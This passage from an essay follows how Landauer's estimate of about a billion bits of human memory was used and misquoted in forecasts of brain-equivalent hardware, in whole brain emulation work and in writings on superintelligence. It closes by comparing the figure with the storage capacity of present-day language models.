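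A simpler explanation is that the brain needs redundancy because synapses are unreliable. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten needs about 1,300 signals before its random variation averages out to 8 per cent. At one signal per second, that takes 22 minutes. This is too slow for remembering a name, but 1,300 synapses holding the same value could give an equally precise answer at once. The number of distinguishable synapse sizes determines how much information an ideal observer with a microscope could read, but the rest of the brain may be able to read far less.

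Many synapses are also involved in seeing, moving and breathing. Some of these functions depend on learning, so some of the brain's apparently spare capacity may hold learned information that Landauer's tests missed.

These two explanations could account for the gap without any special provision for flexible retrieval. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. If it took 1,300 synapses to store each value reliably, that would fall to 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits. If one per cent of those held the kind of facts that memory tests ask about, 3.6 billion bits would be left, close to Landauer's estimate. The close match means little, because the one per cent is arbitrary and many synapses are more reliable than the ones in this example. But the gap is small enough that it could be explained without an unusual theory of memory.

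## How the number entered estimates of brain-equivalent hardware

Merkle wanted to know how much memory a machine would need to match a person. He considered counting synapses a "hardware guessing game", which Landauer had avoided by testing what people remember. Because Landauer's estimate was so small, Merkle concluded that people could build a device with human skills and abilities "with little more hardware than we now have", if they knew how to organise that hardware.

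In 1988 a laboratory could buy a disk of a few hundred megabytes, though it was expensive. Merkle would have been right if a mind needed only enough storage for what it has learned, but a machine also needs a program that can use its memories, working space while it thinks, and enough speed. Merkle admits that Landauer's figure leaves out working memory, the small store people use for what they are currently thinking about.

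Landauer also left out inborn knowledge, which a machine would need in some form. The genome puts a rough limit on the amount. It has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds no more than six billion bits, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Adding Landauer's billion gives seven billion bits, or just under 900 megabytes. This supports Merkle's case, because even a generous allowance for inborn knowledge leaves the total far below the synapse counts.

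A short description can produce something very large. A program of a few kilobytes can need gigabytes of memory while it draws a detailed landscape from a formula. Similarly, a genome of under a gigabyte directs the growth of a brain with some 10¹⁴ synapses. Landauer's number is little help in estimating how much of that structure a working mind needs at any one moment.

Merkle discussed speed in a companion article, *Brain limits*. He expected hardware to overtake the brain soon and called software a major challenge. He pointed to the TF-1, a machine IBM was building to do 10¹² operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) lists Merkle's estimates of the brain's speed, which range from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The TF-1 would have matched the lowest estimate but been ten thousand times too slow for the highest. Whether a human-level machine needed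 "little more hardware" therefore depended much more on the brain's speed than on the memory capacity Landauer estimated.

### The whole brain emulation roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a software model that behaves like the original. Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop that Merkle attended. In an appendix, they collect about twenty estimates of the brain's speed and memory. Landauer's memory estimate is the lowest, at 1.5 billion bits, or a billion after allowing for forgetting. The next lowest is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 10¹², and the highest is 10⁸⁴³², which they note is far more than physics allows.

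Sandberg and Bostrom say that their figure of 1.5 billion bits assumes two bits per second during conscious time, but 70 years of 16-hour days at that rate come to 2.9 billion bits, about twice as much. The figure would fit a person of about 36, or a rate of one bit per second over 70 years. The appendix also has at least one clear error. Its last entry gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for a detailed model of every neuron, but the assumptions beside it multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷.

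Landauer's paper contains more than one total, which may explain the discrepancy. *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, by the computer scientist Michael Lesk, lists five: 1.8, 3.4, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5 billion bits. Lesk worked at Bell Communications Research, as Landauer had when he made the estimate. The five totals average 1.8 billion bits, or 227 megabytes. They agree on the order of magnitude but not much more closely, since the highest is about seven times the lowest.

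In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom list Landauer's estimate under the most abstract way of modelling a brain, as perhaps a few hundred functional modules with no neurons in them. This is reasonable, since Landauer made no assumptions about neurons. But when they estimate how much storage an emulation would need, they put question marks at this level instead of using Landauer's figure.

The next level up in detail has 100,000 brain regions and ten million connections. At three bytes per connection, that takes 30 megabytes, about a quarter of Landauer's 125. If he is right, the connections between regions can't hold everything an adult remembers, and a model at this level would have to keep most memories inside the regions. Sandberg and Bostrom don't draw this conclusion, but it is probably the best use they could have made of the estimate, because a lower bound on what people remember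 can rule out models that are too small.

They estimate that a spiking neural network, which models individual neurons sending each other electrical pulses, would need 8,000 terabytes of memory. They assume 10¹⁵ connections at eight bytes each, four of which record where the connection goes. This is 64 million times Landauer's billion bits. They also estimate that the memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years, so a 64-million-fold increase takes about 37 years. They project that a million dollars would buy 8,000 terabytes in 2019. On the same trend, it would have bought Landauer's billion bits in about 1982.

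The two figures are so far apart because emulation means copying a brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that an emulator needs to know how the brain's parts behave but not why the whole works. Someone who doesn't know which details of a synapse matter has to store all the ones that might. Merkle instead assumes that the builders of his device know how to organise a mind and can leave out everything it doesn't need. Landauer's number could only be useful to builders with that knowledge, which nobody had in 1988 or 2008.

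### Bostrom's other writings and AI Impacts

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) had already estimated the hardware needed for human-level AI without mentioning Landauer in the text. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each and thought one byte per synapse was a reasonable guess, for a total of 500 terabytes. He did not treat memory as a constraint, because computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Simulating every neuron would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a fast enough machine would have about 200 times the memory it needed. Using Landauer's billion bits (125 megabytes) instead of 500 terabytes would therefore not have changed Bostrom's forecast.

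The billion bits appear in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a list of advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. He cites an estimate that puts an adult's stored information at around a billion bits, and notes that even a cheap smartphone holds roughly a hundred times as much. The comparison was about right, since a phone with eight gigabytes of storage holds 64 billion bits. In the sentence before, Bostrom says it is unclear whether people ever fill their long-term memory. He was more careful than Merkle had been about the difference between what people store and what they could store. The quotation site organism.earth includes the smartphone line but omits the sentence before it.

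Bostrom took the number as a sign of how far a machine could surpass people, whereas Merkle had taken it as a sign of how little memory a machine would need. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom imagines a system that reads everything in the Library of Congress within weeks, and points out that this is useless if the system can't store what it reads. Lesk puts the library's books at 20 terabytes of text, 160,000 times Landauer's estimate. Bostrom's argument depends only on human memory being small by the standards of computers, so it would hold even if Landauer were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

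AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, doesn't mention Landauer in *Information storage in the brain* (2020). Its best guess of 10 to 100 terabytes comes from a 2012 article by the journalist Forrest Wickman, who reported it as the usual view among computational neuroscientists. AI Impacts' own count of synapses, at one byte each, would give 180 to 320 terabytes, but the group deferred to the supposed consensus. Other people then used the 10 to 100 terabyte figure, although the support for it is rather thin.

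One of those people was the economist Robin Hanson, who was finishing *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated people. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) explains that he wanted to know how slowly the slowest emulations would run. Running an emulation at half speed halves the cost of computing but not the cost of memory, so slowing down further saves little once memory is the main expense. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed, at which a mind running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

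If Hanson had used Landauer's figure for memory, the same mind would have experienced a few minutes at most. He was right to use the hardware figure instead, because an emulation has to store the whole copied brain, including all the synapses that hold no memories.

The table compares these storage figures with Landauer's billion bits.

| What the machine stores | Storage | Compared with 10⁹ bits |
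|---|---|---|
| Connections between brain regions | 30 megabytes | 0.24 times |
| AI Impacts' best guess for the brain | 10 to 100 terabytes | 80,000 to 800,000 times |
| One byte for each of 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 500 terabytes | 4 million times |
| A spiking neural network | 8,000 terabytes | 64 million times |

### Mailing lists and misquotations

The estimate also circulated among the extropians, futurists who discussed life extension, mind uploading and machine intelligence on a mailing list. Robert Bradbury used it in *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2001) to argue against much larger numbers from the computer scientist Pierre Baldi. Baldi had estimated that a lifetime of experience contains about 10¹⁸ bits and that the structure of a brain takes at least 10²⁷. Bradbury replied that long-term memory holds "no more than of the order of 10^9 bits", and that Baldi's second figure would require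 10¹³ bits for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections.

Bradbury's objection to the 10²⁷ bits is good, but it doesn't depend on Landauer's estimate. His objection to the 10¹⁸ bits does, and it treats an estimate of how much people remember as a limit on how much they can remember. He also took the estimate to be about recall, although many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice. He ended by wondering what "Anders" would think, presumably Anders Sandberg, who put the same estimate into the roadmap seven years later.

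By 2010 people usually found Landauer's estimate through Merkle's article. When someone on the extropians' list asked where the figure of a few bits per second came from, Keith Henson told him to try Google and pasted in the whole of Merkle's article, which was the first result for human memory capacity in bytes (Henson 2010, *extropy-chat Digest, Vol 81, Issue 37*). Broderick (2010), in *few bits per second*, then offered the physicist Evan Harris Walker's figure of 500 million bits per second for consciousness, though he seriously doubted it. Even if Walker was right, he was estimating how much people are conscious of, whereas Landauer estimated how much they remember.

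Many readers knew the estimate only from a one-page summary, and some later sources misreport it by a wide margin. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (Knight, 2025) credits Landauer with an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, at least ten thousand times his actual figure. It dates his paper to 2001 but gives the volume and page numbers of the 1986 article. Slides for a university psychology course cite the same article for a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits.

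Knight calculates that a lifetime of conscious experience requires 9.5 × 10¹⁵ bits and that the brain's synapses can hold only 2.8 × 10¹⁵. The mistake matters because he presents Landauer's work as independent support for the second figure. Landauer's actual estimate of about a billion bits is nearly three million times smaller. It doesn't support Knight's figure, but it doesn't refute it either, because people may remember far less than their synapses could hold.

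The wrong numbers look like estimates of the brain's hardware. In the same paragraph as Landauer's estimate, Lesk says that the brain has between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ neurons, or 1,000 to 100,000 neurons for each bit. The brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, so Lesk's range seems closer to a count of synapses. If Landauer's article makes a similar comparison, a hurried reader could easily mistake the hardware range for his result. Knight's range falls within Lesk's, and the top of the range on the slides is the highest synapse count in Merkle's article. This explanation is only a guess, and both errors could have come from an intermediate textbook.

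Lesk himself made a smaller slip. He says Landauer found that people take in and remember about a byte a second, four times the rate Merkle reports. From this he calculates two gigabytes over a lifetime, including time asleep, which is about nine times the average he worked out in the previous paragraph.

### A comparison with language models

Merkle could not test his inference, because in 1988 nobody had a machine that learned anything like what a person learns. Language models now make a rough test possible. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers have measured how much information each parameter holds.

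*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that models trained on invented biographies could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter after around a thousand exposures to each fact, and about one bit after a hundred. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings, where there is nothing to learn but the strings themselves.

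A model that can remember two bits per parameter would need 500 million parameters to hold a billion bits, and one that can remember 3.6 bits per parameter would need 280 million. The five totals that Lesk lists would widen the range to between 140 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Models of these sizes are small. One with 500 million parameters, each stored in the usual two bytes, would take up a gigabyte and run on a phone.

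Two models released in 2025 are close to these sizes, and neither can do nearly as much as an educated adult. Google's Gemma 3 270M is almost exactly the smaller size. It can follow simple instructions, and Google recommended it for narrow jobs such as sorting text or extracting names and dates from documents, preferably after extra training for the job. Qwen3-0.6B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is slightly larger than the larger size. It can solve many school mathematics problems if it reasons step by step, but it gets a lot of general knowledge wrong and loses track of complicated tasks.

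So room for a billion bits is not enough, at least with the training methods of 2025. This is consistent with what Merkle wrote, because he made everything depend on finding the correct way to organise the hardware, and nobody thinks these models are organised in the best possible way. It does count against a simpler reading of him, on which a machine with the right amount of storage is most of the way to matching a brain. Small models have also kept improving without getting bigger, which would not happen if size were their only limit.

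There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The measurements of bits per parameter come from rote learning, but a useful model also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else it does with its facts. A small model trained on the internet stores scraps of code, product listings and a dozen languages, while a person's billion bits are mostly about that person's own life. A better design might also keep Landauer's 125 megabytes in an ordinary database instead of in the model's parameters. His experiments don't show how large the part that does the thinking would then have to be.

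Larger models offer more support for Merkle. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up one terabyte at one byte each. That is 8,000 times Landauer's estimate but one eight-thousandth of what Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for a spiking neural network. The model can write substantial programs and answer difficult science questions. A machine can evidently do a good deal of human intellectual work with far less storage than copying a brain would take, though it is still unknown how far below a terabyte it could go.
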